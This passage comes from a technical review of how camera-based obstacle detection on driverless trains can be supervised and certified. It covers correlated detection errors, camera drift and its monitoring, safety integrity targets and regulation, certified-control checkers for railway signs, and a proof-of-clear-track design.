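*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to test the whole system without running a train. The researchers connected a real sign-detection network and its checker to a formal model of a train. They can then simulate many journeys and estimate how often the train breaks a safety rule, rather than how often the network misreads an image.

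### Why successive frames are not independent trials

If each frame had an independent 0.1% chance of false rejection, five rejections in ten frames would happen less than once in 100 million hours. Real trains would slow down far more often, because successive frames look alike, so false rejections come in runs. Missed detections also come in runs. If a network misses someone in a dark coat against a dark hedge, it is likely to miss them again in the next frame, which looks almost the same.

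*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) represents this with a two-state Markov chain. An object is either detected or missed, and the chance of switching depends only on the current state. Let *a* be the chance per frame that a detected object becomes missed, and *b* the chance per frame that a missed object becomes detected. The network then misses the object in *a*/(*a* + *b*) of frames, and each run of missed frames lasts 1/*b* frames on average.

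Two networks can both miss a person in 10% of frames and still differ greatly in safety, depending on how many frames in a row they miss. If these gaps last two frames on average, only 0.2% of them last a second or longer, compared with 83% if they last 50 frames on average.

In simulations of a car following another vehicle, Piazzoni and colleagues found that the length of gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the average detection rate did. Raising the detection rate above about 75% did not reduce collisions further. Short gaps can still be dangerous. When the software kept losing track of a pedestrian crossing the road, it could not estimate the pedestrian's speed and failed to brake.

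Dependence between frames also makes test results less certain than the number of frames suggests. For the two-state chain, *n* successive frames give about as much information on the miss rate as *n*(*a* + *b*)/(2 − *a* − *b*) independent ones. For the network with 50-frame gaps, an hour of video with a person in view contains 36,000 frames but gives only about as much information as 400 independent ones. The runway test has a milder form of this problem. If its 2,212 images were independent, the 95% margin of error on the 20.2% error rate would be about 1.7 percentage points. If all images of a runway succeeded or failed together, there would be only 79 independent trials, and the margin would be about 9 points.

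A better unit for a railway is the encounter, meaning one approach to one obstacle. An encounter counts as a success if the train detects the obstacle, or rejects the frames and starts its fallback, early enough to stop. *The missing link* (2021) argues that hazards for cars arise from sequences of errors, so a safety case has to state how the error rate per frame relates to the rate of dangerous sequences.

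*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) assumes that a driverless freight train meets an obstacle or degraded images twice every 24 hours. If two detection channels fail independently, each in 4% of these events, both fail in 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of them. That gives (2/24) × 0.0016 ≈ 0.00013 dangerous failures an hour, or one about every 7,500 hours. If 20% of one channel's failures have a cause that also defeats the other, there is one about every 1,300 hours.

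Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether the two channels rely on the same pixels. They accept that bad weather can still affect both channels, but expect at least one to detect it, for example because successive images look identical in thick fog. The frosted-glass result suggests that moderate degradation is harder to detect, so a railway would need to test this assumption in light mist and drizzle as well as in thick fog.

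## How supervision fails as camera inputs drift

Engineers set a supervisor's cut-offs using images recorded before the train enters service. The camera then runs for years, and its images come to differ from those used in development, a change called drift. Drift can take a fraction of a second, when mud hits the lens, or months, when dust builds up on it.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* distinguishes two kinds of change. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same, as with a dirty lens. In a semantic shift, the right answer for a given input changes. For example, if a railway started requiring trains to slow for workers beside the neighbouring track, the images would look the same as before, so no check on the images could show that the model was out of date.

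The table covers nine input changes and the three main kinds of check. Its entries follow from how the checks work, not from measurements.

| Change | Effect on the image | Likely effect on the model | Do written rules detect it? | Do image statistics? | Does a learned detector? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel exit | Nearly white for a moment | Misses most objects | Yes, from the map | Yes | Probably |
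| Low sun | Glare, long shadows | Misses people near the glare | Usually, from map and clock | If the glare is large | Probably |
| Splash on the lens | Blocked or blurred patch | Misses people behind the patch | No | If the patch is large | If the patch is large |
| Dirt film | Contrast and edges slowly fade | Loses distant people first | No | Late | Late |
| Sensor ageing | More noise, dead pixels | Misses more in dim light | No | Late | Possibly |
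| Shifted mount | Whole scene moves slightly | Finds people but misplaces them | Only with a motion sensor on the mount | No | Rarely |
| Growing vegetation | Plants cover rails and sightlines | Loses the track or people behind leaves | No | Rarely | Possibly |
| New rolling stock | Unfamiliar shapes and colours | May miss trains | Only if the ODD lists train types | No | Possibly |
| Change of season | Snow, bare trees, weaker light | Depends on the training data | Partly, from the date | Partly | Often, even when the model copes |

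### Sudden changes

A tunnel exit is the easiest of these to handle, because the map shows where it is and the brightness check confirms it. The camera's exposure is still set for the dark, so its first frames in daylight are nearly white. If the camera takes half a second to adapt, it records five useless frames while the regional train travels 17 m.

The clock and map predict low sun fairly well, but not its reflections. On a clear evening, the sun can be behind the train and still dazzle the camera by reflecting off a station's glass front. The low-sun rule compares the sun's direction with that of the track, so it passes the frame, and only a check on the image can detect the glare.

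A splash on the camera lens cannot be predicted. The nearest measurements of how a blocked or damaged lens affects detection come from road vehicles. In on-road tests for *VALISENS* (2025), a detector's mean average precision (mAP), which combines precision and recall across confidence thresholds and object classes, was 0.65 with a clear lens, 0.54 with a broken one and 0.28 with a leaf over part of it. The project also trained a classifier to recognise such faults from the raw image so that other software could respond to them.

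The position of the dirt matters as well as the amount. *Performance Degradation of Object Detection Neural Networks Under Natural Visual Contamination* (2026) describes tests on six simulated traffic scenes, each in ten versions with increasing amounts of mud. Every network became worse at detecting objects, especially the smallest networks, and mud near the centre of the image was particularly harmful. On straight track, distant people appear near the centre of a train camera's image, which supports a stricter dirt limit there.

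### Weather, darkness and worn lenses

*SynRailObs* reports railway detection results for bad weather. At an 80 m site in Chengdu, Guo and Rambach tested detectors trained on the paper's synthetic images. They fixed a camera 4 m above the ground and used machines to produce rain and smog. The table gives mAP on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Condition | YOLOv5-s | NanoDet | Faster R-CNN | RE-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
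| Normal | 58.7 | 59.2 | 59.1 | 63.7 |
| Rain | 52.4 | 51.1 | 49.7 | 53.9 |
| Fog | 38.9 | 36.1 | 40.9 | 46.8 |
| Dark | 31.8 | 30.7 | 29.1 | 34.1 |

On average, the score fell by 14% in rain, 32% in fog and 48% in darkness. Guo and Rambach suspect that their training images included too few foggy and dark scenes. If so, a detector for unfamiliar images has a fair chance of flagging fog and darkness. Rain is harder for a supervisor because the training images included rainy scenes, so a rainy frame can be inside the ODD and look familiar even though the model does worse on it.

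*From Point Clouds to Predictive Maintenance*, a review of railway monitoring, cites a study in which rain, snow and fog reduced the accuracy of camera-based detection by 31.1% to 60.4%. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) found that detection with road cameras was least stable at night. In fog, its detector found fewer objects overall but still found large vehicles. Detecting a lorry in fog is therefore little evidence that a train's camera system would detect a person. Radar could provide an independent check, since *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* rates its robustness to weather as very high and that of ordinary cameras as low.

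Lasting damage has less predictable effects. *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation* (Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of two cars with treated acrylic panels in front of their windscreen cameras. The panels were sandblasted to imitate scratches, treated with silicone sealant to imitate tree sap, tinted, or coated with shellac. On one car, the tint, sealant and shellac greatly reduced detection of both lane lines, although this car missed the dashed line about 60% of the time even without a panel. The other car performed much better, and a medium amount of sealant caused hardly any errors, while smaller and larger amounts caused more. Each panel had only one run, so this may be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a model's errors rise steadily with the amount of dirt.

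Stowe and colleagues also tested how soon a car reports a damaged sensor, though on radar rather than a camera. They applied a heavy layer of a coating that had already disabled the car's collision warning in lighter amounts. The car reported a fault only after about 15 minutes of testing, in which time the regional train would cover 30 km at top speed.

### A camera that has moved

Vibration and temperature changes can slowly turn a camera on its mount. If the regional train's camera turns by 0.2 degrees, the scene shifts by about 40 pixels, or 1% of the frame's width. Brightness and edges stay the same, and the network still detects a person on the track. But if the software takes the course of the track from a map, its estimate of where a person 540 m away is standing will be about 1.9 m too far to one side. Someone in the middle of the track then appears to be 1.2 m outside the nearer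 rail. Under the Dutch train's rules, the train would slow down for that person but not stop.

The position error grows in proportion to distance, as *RECO* (2026) also notes for roadside cameras. Tests with nearby objects can therefore miss a shift that matters at braking distance.

A stereo camera is also vulnerable to small changes in lens alignment, because it calculates distance from the difference in an object's position between its two images, called the disparity. The Dutch camera's field of view implies a focal length of about 1,370 pixels. If its two lenses were half a metre apart, a person 100 m away would have a disparity of 1,370 × 0.5/100 ≈ 6.8 pixels. Turning one lens by 0.05 degrees could reduce this by 1.2 pixels, and the software would then place the person 121 m away.

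*Calibration-Accuracy Measurement in Railway Overlapping Multi-Camera Systems*, by Aranjuelo, Iñiguez de Gordoa and colleagues, describes a way to check whether two train cameras with overlapping views are correctly aligned. The software projects both images onto the ground, as if seen from above, and divides the overlap into rings around the camera. It then compares the visual features in each ring, giving more weight to the nearer rings, where the images hold more detail. The features match closely if the cameras are correctly aligned.

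The team tested this on 1,152 synthetic images of town and country scenes in sun, fog and rain. They moved one camera by up to 6 cm or turned it by up to 3 degrees, and left the other in place. Similarity fell as the misalignment grew, most consistently when the features came from a network trained on railway images. Shifts in position were harder to detect than rotations, especially along two of the three axes.

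This is a promising check for a loose camera, but the smallest rotation tested was 0.25 degrees, five times the regional train's limit. The extra weight on nearby ground also makes small rotations harder to detect, because they matter most far away. If both cameras share a bracket that turns, their images still match. Comparing the rails in the image with their expected position on straight track would reveal that rotation.

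How well software detects misalignment between a camera and LiDAR depends on the size of the error. *Cal or No Cal?* (2025) reports high scores for real-time detection, even with focal-length errors of 3% to 20% that were absent from its network's training data. A 3% error is large for a train because it changes a distance estimate of 540 m by about 16 m. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) found that a check on single frames failed under mild drift. Combining several frames revealed severe rotations, but not reliably enough to decide when software could safely correct the alignment by itself. For now, a suspected shift on a train calls for an inspection.

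### Five ways supervision fails

The ODD specification may omit the condition that has changed. Suppose another operator introduces trains with dark, rounded fronts on the regional train's line. The ODD limits light, weather and speed but has no entry for the appearance of other trains, so every check passes. Neumaier, Eiselein and colleagues (2025) measured something similar in *Development of Data-Factory toolchain and perform ML/AI model training*. Fine-tuning a detector on OSDaR23, the earlier German dataset, greatly improved its performance on test scenes from that dataset, but its mAP for trains on newer recordings was only 0.027. The trains in those recordings looked very different, but most were also far away and in the dark, so new designs account for only part of the failure.

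In other cases, such as the shifted camera, the condition does not change anything the supervisor measures. Aranjuelo and colleagues found that some camera movements are hard to detect even with a dedicated check. Two kinds of drift can also cancel out in a measurement. In a hypothetical ageing camera, dirt removes edges from the image while sensor noise adds false ones, and the total stays normal.

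A threshold can be too loose even when the supervisor measures the right quantity. Engineers may set it loosely to avoid false rejections. In a hypothetical case, a railway allows sharpness to fall by 40% before it rejects a frame, but the network starts to miss distant people after a fall of 15%. Dust on the lens could then keep the loss of sharpness between those two values for weeks.

A single fault may mislead both the supervisor and the model. In *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)*, Bätz, Klasek and colleagues (2026) found a fault in training labels that could do this. RailSem19, the public dataset also used in PROWL's railway test, does not label plants on the track as vegetation. The team trained three networks on RailSem19 and tested them on 65 images with known rail positions. Between the rails, their IoU for low vegetation was 0.1% to 8.2%. The same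 designs reached 33.4% to 39.9% when trained on labels that included these plants. The networks trained on RailSem19 had scored about 40% across whole images, so the problem would not have been apparent from an overall score.

A supervisor trained on the same labels would probably treat overgrown track as ordinary track too. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* cites a comparison of 20 detectors for unfamiliar images, in which unreliable labels clearly reduced performance. Many of the detectors could not tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the model had misclassified.

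Finally, drift can look normal if a railway keeps updating its reference images. Suppose a supervisor compares each day's sharpness with the previous day's and raises an alarm if it falls by 5%. If dust reduces sharpness by 0.4% a day, the alarm never sounds, although only 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 67% of the original sharpness remains after 100 days.

Keeping an older baseline avoids this only if the comparison with it can raise an alarm on its own. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a system that compares new data with an earlier baseline, compares consecutive time windows, and counts outliers. It raises an alarm only when all three tests agree. A slow drift that never shows up between consecutive windows would therefore raise no alarm, even if the comparison with the baseline detected it.

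A fixed baseline for each season, recorded with a clean lens, would be safer for a train. A single baseline from July would raise an alarm every winter. Staff can also compare images from just before and after each cleaning to separate the effect of dirt from that of the season.

### Slow drift that single frames do not reveal

*A Static-to-Temporal Framework for Interpretable Camera Lens Soiling Severity Estimation* notes that many checks for dirty lenses still judge one frame at a time. A worked example with illustrative values shows what such checks can miss.

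The regional train measures the sharpness of the rails in the camera image at 100 mapped places each day. The software adjusts each score for its location. With a clean lens, the adjusted scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. A frame fails if it scores below 60, 4 standard deviations below average. Even this loose limit would cause about one false rejection an hour if the same test ran on every frame.

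The supervisor also averages the latest 100 scores. If the scores vary independently, the standard deviation of this average is 10/√100 = 1, so an alarm limit of 97 is 3 standard deviations below the normal average. If the supervisor tests the average once a day, it raises a false alarm about once every two years.

Dust then lowers the expected score by half a point a day:

| Day | Expected score | Chance that a frame fails (below 60) | Chance that the average raises an alarm (below 97) |
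|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 98 | 0.007% | 16% |
| 6 | 97 | 0.011% | 50% |
| 8 | 96 | 0.016% | 84% |

On day 8, for example, the frame limit is (96 − 60)/10 = 3.6 standard deviations below the expected score, while the expected average is (97 − 96)/1 = 1 standard deviation below its alarm limit. Over the first eight days, there is a 93% chance that all 800 frames pass and a 99% chance that the average raises an alarm.

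For even slower drift, engineers can use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small shortfalls from day to day. If *A* is the day's average, the sum changes each day to

*C* = max(0, previous *C* + 99.5 − *A*)

and the supervisor raises an alarm when *C* exceeds 5. A normal day with an average of 100 reduces the sum by half a point, so chance dips soon disappear. If dust lowers the average by only 0.1 points a day, and random variation is left out, the sum stays at zero until day 5. It then grows by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on, and reaches 5.5 on day 15. The average itself would not reach 97 until day 30.

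*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) makes the same point with simulated control tasks. When a fault builds up over 200 steps, the early steps look almost normal, so detectors that look for sudden outliers find nothing. Methods such as CUSUM are better suited to this gradual rise. When conditions switch abruptly, detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance do almost perfectly. A train needs both kinds of test, because a daily average is too slow to catch a sudden splash on the lens.

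The example's weakest assumption is that the 100 scores are independent, because a gloomy day lowers all of them. If weather shifts the daily average with a standard deviation of 2, the total standard deviation becomes √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2, and a limit of 97 would cause a false alarm on about one clean day in eleven. Lowering the limit to 93.3 restores the original false-alarm rate, but the expected score then takes about 13 days to reach it. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) likewise warns that classical tests such as CUSUM assume stable or known noise, an assumption that does not hold in city driving.

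That work and *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) apply such tests to a model's errors instead of its images. The errors can be measured because the model predicts where other road users will go, and the car can observe moments later where they went. If a train's network misses a person who steps clear in time, the error goes undetected. But the train can count how often the network finds signals and other equipment whose positions are on the map. A falling rate would be direct evidence that the network is getting worse, although it might still find a signal in conditions where it misses a person.

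### After the alarm

When an alarm shows that the inputs have changed, someone has to find out why. Cleaning the lens, replacing the camera, tightening the mount or cutting back the plants restores the original conditions, so the model doesn't need to change. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* recommends planning the response before the system enters service, including what to do immediately, how to assess the alarm's impact and how to correct the cause. For a train, the immediate response could be to reduce its speed or temporarily ban it from running in the affected conditions.

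New rolling stock or a changed climate will not go away, so the railway has to either exclude the condition from the ODD permanently or extend the model to cover it. Extending the model starts with making new recordings. Neumaier and colleagues identify collecting, labelling and checking data as the bottleneck for deployment, and report a clear lack of data for heavy rain, dense fog and direct sun at sunrise or sunset. Existing recordings may also be hard to use, as when the team left French data out of its evaluation because SNCF had labelled it under a different scheme.

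Retraining can also make the model worse at tasks it already does well. Fine-tuning on OSDaR23 raised the detector's mAP on the newer recordings from zero to 0.027 for trains, but lowered it from 0.345 to 0.281 for people. A railway therefore has to repeat its old tests as well as run new ones.

In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Alstom's engineers consider it feasible to detect when inputs depart from the ODD and the training data. They argue that responding to such a departure is harder, because retraining also requires change management for the ODD, which is "costly and long".

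In the regional train's ODD, adding twilight as a fourth band for light would create 3⁷ = 2,187 new combinations on top of the original 6,561, because each of the other seven conditions has three bands. Retraining also changes the network, which makes the evidence for the original combinations out of date, so all 8,748 combinations would need new evidence.

Alstom's engineers want standard, industrial methods for managing ODDs to reduce this work, along with software that continuously assesses models in service without human intervention. Automation could greatly speed up rerunning old tests and counting the images in each cell. It would help less with new cells, because someone still has to record or simulate the scenes they cover, such as a person on the track at twilight. Preparing for predictable changes in advance takes less work. For example, a railway that collects a full year of images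 before opening the service should not have to retrain its model when the first snow falls.

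## Safety approval and the additional checks it requires

Before a driverless train enters service, its supplier must convince an independent assessor that it is acceptably safe. In the European Union, Regulation 402/2013 sets out the process. *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance* (Walter and Hegemann, 2024) applies it to a Deutsche Bahn robot that inspects trains from below. The applicant defines the system, lists its hazards and shows that each risk is acceptable. It can show this by following a recognised code of practice, by comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or by estimating the risk explicitly.

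For a camera that looks for obstacles, the first two routes are largely unavailable. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, find no universal rules for safety-critical machine learning in any industry. Driverless metros are a poor comparison because they run in protected surroundings. That leaves explicit estimation, which needs a target to compare the estimate with.

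### Integrity levels and tolerable hazard rates

A tolerable hazard rate is the highest acceptable rate of dangerous failures for one function. Railway standards group these rates into four safety integrity levels (SILs), which *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* lists:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in this many years of continuous running |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 |
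| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 |

On the Copenhagen metro, for example, control of the doors is SIL 3 and control of the speed profile is SIL 4.

Nobody can demonstrate such rates just by running trains. To be 95% confident that a function fails less than once in 10⁷ hours, engineers would need about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 100 trains running 18 hours a day would take 46 years to reach that total. For conventional software, the standards rely instead on rules for how people write, review and test the code, which become stricter as the SIL rises.

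Neural networks do not fit those rules. Thomas and Conrad explain that engineers can trace a line of ordinary code to the requirement it fulfils, but cannot trace a network's weights to a requirement such as "detect a child at 355 m". Code coverage, the share of the code that tests run, also shows almost nothing about how a network behaves, because a single random image can run most of the network's code.

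### What the standards and the law say about AI

The current European standard for railway software is EN 50716, which was published in 2023 and replaced EN 50128 and EN 50657. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) write in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* that the standard describes the challenges of AI only abstractly, in an annex. Thomas and Conrad add that it gives no guidance on when a railway may use AI or how to certify it.

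ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, comes from outside the railway sector but gives more detailed advice. It covers three categories: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The regional train's perception component belongs in the first category, as does a supervisor that uses a neural network. A supervisor built from written rules belongs in the second.

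TR 5469 is non-binding guidance, but Ladkin (2024) warns in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that courts and other organisations treat such documents as the profession's view of how things should be. India has adopted the text unchanged as a national standard, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024).

Ladkin mainly criticizes TR 5469 for describing an AI system as a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that uses the model, for instance to make a prediction. TR 5469 assigns the algorithm no safety role of its own and suggests that existing methods can often ensure its integrity. Ladkin compares this description with an experimental NASA F-15 aircraft in which a neural network adjusted the flight controls. The network sent commands to the control surfaces, and a wrong command could cause harm directly. He concludes that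 the document's approach does not apply to such controllers. He also objects that TR 5469 never defines "model" or "algorithm", although other international standards define "algorithm" in several conflicting ways.

The first objection matters less for a train camera, because the perception component only makes predictions and separate software operates the brakes. The second matters for any system. For example, a supplier and an assessor could disagree about whether the step that discards low-confidence detections belongs to the model or to the algorithm, and therefore about which methods have to cover it. Ladkin sets a simpler requirement, that someone must argue that the model is accurate on the queries the system will put to it. For a camera, the ODD describes those queries.

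A successor, TS 22440, is still in development. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1 as requirements for the same three uses of AI, to be read alongside existing safety standards. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, will contain examples and was a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

The EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight in high-risk uses of AI, which Alstom's engineers believe include many railway uses. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* reports that an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it postponed the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The new date for AI built into products under the safety laws in section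 A of the Act's Annex I is 2 August 2028.

Neither date determines which rules a train's obstacle detector must follow. The Act's original 2024 text lists the EU directive on railway interoperability in section B of that annex. Most of the high-risk duties do not apply directly to section B products, but EU lawmakers must take them into account when writing new rules for those sectors. Walter and Hegemann found too little technical detail in the Act to build a safety argument, and their requirements under Regulation 402/2013 already covered its duties for high-risk systems.

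### Choosing a safety target

Researchers disagree widely about how reliable obstacle detection has to be. Thomas and Conrad cite an analysis that assigned SIL 1 to SIL 3 to various driving functions, with SIL 3 only in exceptional cases. The safe.trAIn project chose a 1% probability of failure on demand, meaning the system may fail in one of every hundred situations where it is needed. Gleirscher and colleagues aim for fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour on freight trains.

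To compare a failure rate per hour with one per demand, engineers need to know how often demands occur. At the rate that Gleirscher and colleagues assume, two in 24 hours, the proposals compare as follows:

| Target | Failures per hour | Failures per demand |
|---|---|---|
| As good as a driver, from collisions avoided | 0.06 | 70% |
| As good as a driver, from a general human error rate | 10⁻³ | 1.2% |
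| safe.trAIn | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1% |
| Upper limit of SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.012% |
| Upper limit of SIL 3, the Bremen target | 10⁻⁷ | 0.00012% |

The strictest target is more than half a million times as demanding as the most lenient. Part of the gap depends on the assumed number of demands, meaning how often a train meets an obstacle. If that happened once in 100,000 hours, a 1% failure rate would be enough to reach 10⁻⁷ an hour. A railway that adopts safe.trAIn's objective therefore needs good data on how often people and objects are on its tracks. Lennart Kilian of Siemens Mobility writes in an abstract in the Safety Critical Systems Club's *New Developments in Rail Safety Systems* (2025) that the choice of a probability on demand has caused controversy.

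The two driver-based targets differ because they measure different things. The error rate of one in a thousand hours is a general assumption about people, which Thomas and Conrad call simplistic. The 70% comes from a study they cite, which found that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility. Many of the other collisions happen because the train cannot stop in time, so the figure is a poor measure of how often drivers fail to see an obstacle. A camera that matched it might still be much worse than a driver at seeing obstacles. A German working group is preparing a specification on human performance, DIN SPEC 91516, which may provide a better basis for these targets.

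The 1% objective is practical to test because about 300 independent encounters without a miss are enough, whereas the Bremen target would need 2.5 million.

### What safe.trAIn could and could not show

Zeller and Schnitzer built safe.trAIn's safety argument around a list of 22 "AI safety concerns", such as inaccurate labels or a lack of robustness. Engineers first adapt each concern to the train. For robustness, they consider fog and heavy rain, which would not matter to a vehicle inside a factory. They then set a checkable requirement, if possible with a numerical threshold, and assign it to the stage of development that will produce the evidence. A diagram connects each piece of evidence to the claim that the train is safe.

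The project identified suitable methods for many concerns. Training curves can show whether a network has merely memorised its training images, and statistical tools can find gaps in the data. Tests on the onboard computer show whether the network runs fast enough. An automated pipeline produces some of this evidence, which should make it easier to produce again after retraining.

The argument still depends heavily on judgement. Experts have to set many of the thresholds because nobody can calculate how much, say, a 2% error in the labels increases the risk of a collision. The list of concerns may also be incomplete, as Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge, so dealing with all 22 would not prove that the train is safe.

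For four concerns, the project could not demonstrate adequate mitigation:

- **Synthetic data.** Methods exist to measure the gap between generated and real images, but Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that shows the problem to be under control.
- **Corner cases.** The project would have needed a way to find the rare, difficult situations within the ODD and show that the network handles them. In service, it would also have needed reliable out-of-distribution detection. PROWL, the project's detector for unknown objects, did not close this gap.
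- **Uncertainty.** The project did not address reliable monitoring of the network's uncertainty in operation.
- **Data drift.** Monitors for changes in the inputs and for falling performance exist, but the project did not apply them to its train.

Three of the four checks require a supervisor that works while the train is running. The project therefore made the most progress on evidence gathered before the train enters service, and the least on the supervisor, which has to keep that evidence valid afterwards.

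Zeller and Schnitzer set aside a further concern, concept drift, arguing that obstacles will not change much, since people will not evolve during a train's lifetime. This holds for people, but rolling stock is more likely to change in that time.

### What an ODD supervisor adds to a safety case

A supplier's test results apply only to the conditions it tested. The ODD specifies those conditions, and the supervisor provides evidence that the train relies on its camera only when they hold. Zeller and Schnitzer combine several kinds of evidence from the process of defining the ODD to argue that it is sufficiently complete and consistent. Thomas and Conrad would also turn each micro-ODD into a separate requirement. Engineers could then check that the training data cover each micro-ODD and that the network works there. This would partly restore the link between requirements and tests, which is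 lost when a system uses neural networks.

This gives the assessor something concrete to examine, but it takes a lot of work. Engineers would need nearly two million encounters to show a failure rate below 1% separately in each of the regional train's 6,561 combinations of conditions. In practice, they would have to argue that many combinations are similar enough to share evidence.

A simple calculation shows how much the supervisor can contribute. Let *u* be the share of encounters with obstacles that happen outside the ODD, *p* the network's miss rate inside it and *r* the miss rate outside. Let *q* be the chance that the supervisor wrongly accepts an encounter outside the ODD. If the fallback always works, the train fails in this share of encounters:

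(1 − *u*)*p* + *uqr*

Suppose that 5% of encounters happen outside the ODD, and that the network misses half of all obstacles there and 0.5% inside the ODD. Without a supervisor (*q* = 1), the train fails in about 3% of encounters. A supervisor that wrongly accepts 10% of the encounters outside the ODD reduces this to 0.7%, which meets safe.trAIn's objective. But if the network misses 2% of obstacles inside the ODD, the train fails in 1.9% of encounters even with a perfect supervisor.

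The first term, (1 − *u*)*p*, covers the errors on acceptable images. No ODD supervisor can reduce it, because the supervisor checks the conditions, not the network's answer. In the air taxi trial, the network made errors of this kind when it missed mannequins even though the flight rules were met. Catching such errors requires checking the answer or comparing it with a second one.

### Certified control for railway signs

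One approach is to have the network output evidence for its answer that simple software can check. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* applies this to three signs used in shunting yards, one meaning stop and two allowing the train to pass. All three show a similar pattern of two half-discs, at different angles.

A YOLOv8 network detects a sign and outputs a "certificate" consisting of the image, the type of sign and a box around it. A checker then crops the image to the box and looks for two separate outlines of similar area and direction. It compares their angle with the one expected for that sign, which is 0 degrees for stop and 45 or 90 degrees for the others. The checker uses no machine learning and takes about 0.7 ms, compared with 2 to 8 ms for the network.

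The researchers tested three sizes of network on 45,472 generated images, made by pasting 74,935 altered signs onto views from real trains.

| Network | Wrong detections, before and after | Correct detections, before and after | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 17,440 → 1 | 40,563 → 32,902 | 19% |
| Small | 3,044 → 1 | 49,052 → 39,843 | 19% |
| Medium | 10,135 → 0 | 41,598 → 37,793 | 9% |

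The checker is a simple program, yet it removed almost every wrong detection. It is especially useful for preventing a train from misreading a stop sign as permission to pass. But it also discarded up to a fifth of the correct detections, and some of those would be stop signs. The train should therefore treat a rejected sign as a reason to stop until it has more information.

The test was also easier than real service because the researchers made all the signs from a small number of originals, so it lacked the variety of bent, faded or partly hidden signs in a real yard. They have not yet formally verified the checker.

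The checker cannot recover signs that the network misses, and even before checking, the best network correctly detected only about 65% of all signs. Because a map shows where the signs stand, the train can assume "stop" if it finds none at a mapped position. This fallback does not work for people, because no map shows where a person will step onto the track. A simple checker would also be much harder to write for people, because they have no fixed geometry like two half-discs.

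### Proving that the track is clear

In a proof of concept by the French company CLEARSY and the International Union of Railways (UIC), the network has to show that the track is clear, rather than detect obstacles. If it cannot show this, the train is not allowed to proceed. This avoids the ambiguity of an empty list of detections, which could mean either that the track is clear or that the network missed an obstacle.

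Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, describes how it works:

1. A network receives the image from one front camera and marks the path of clear track.
2. A safety controller without machine learning looks for the edges of the rails along that path, in the image from a second camera.
3. The controller checks that the rails are parallel and 1,435 mm apart, with plausible curves and slopes.
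4. It calculates the distance to the end of the verified path. If any check fails, the distance is zero.

The distance must never exceed the length of track that is actually clear. The argument for this depends only on the controller, so the network can be wrong without making the train unsafe. The team trained the network on just 650 images from a train simulation game and reached an accuracy of about 90%. That would be far too low if safety depended on the network being right, but here its errors should only shorten the distance.

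The design also responds well to poor visibility, without the controller needing to recognise fog. If fog or dirt hides the rails, the controller can verify less track, so the train has to slow down.

However, a person can stand between the rails without hiding them from the camera. This leaves a gap in the controller's main assumption, stated by Henon, that nothing except a clear track can look like two parallel lines 1,435 mm apart. Suppose the camera is above the middle of a straight track and someone half a metre wide stands midway between the rails, 100 m ahead. Their body would not block the camera's view of either rail until about 290 m ahead, so the controller could find two perfect rails for nearly 200 m beyond the person. The network might end its path at the person's feet, but the safety argument is not supposed to depend on the network.

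Checking the surface between the rails could close this gap, although ballast, sleepers, weeds and snow vary far more than the distance between two rails. The controller would also need to check the space beside and above the track, where a lorry's overhanging load or a low branch can be in the train's way.

Range is another limit. Henon notes that accuracy at a distance is poor without a zoom lens. Even in the regional train's much sharper images, a rail head about 7 cm wide would be only 1.5 pixels across at 540 m. The slides give no measured failure rate for the controller and present it as a demonstration, not a product.

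### Networks that vote

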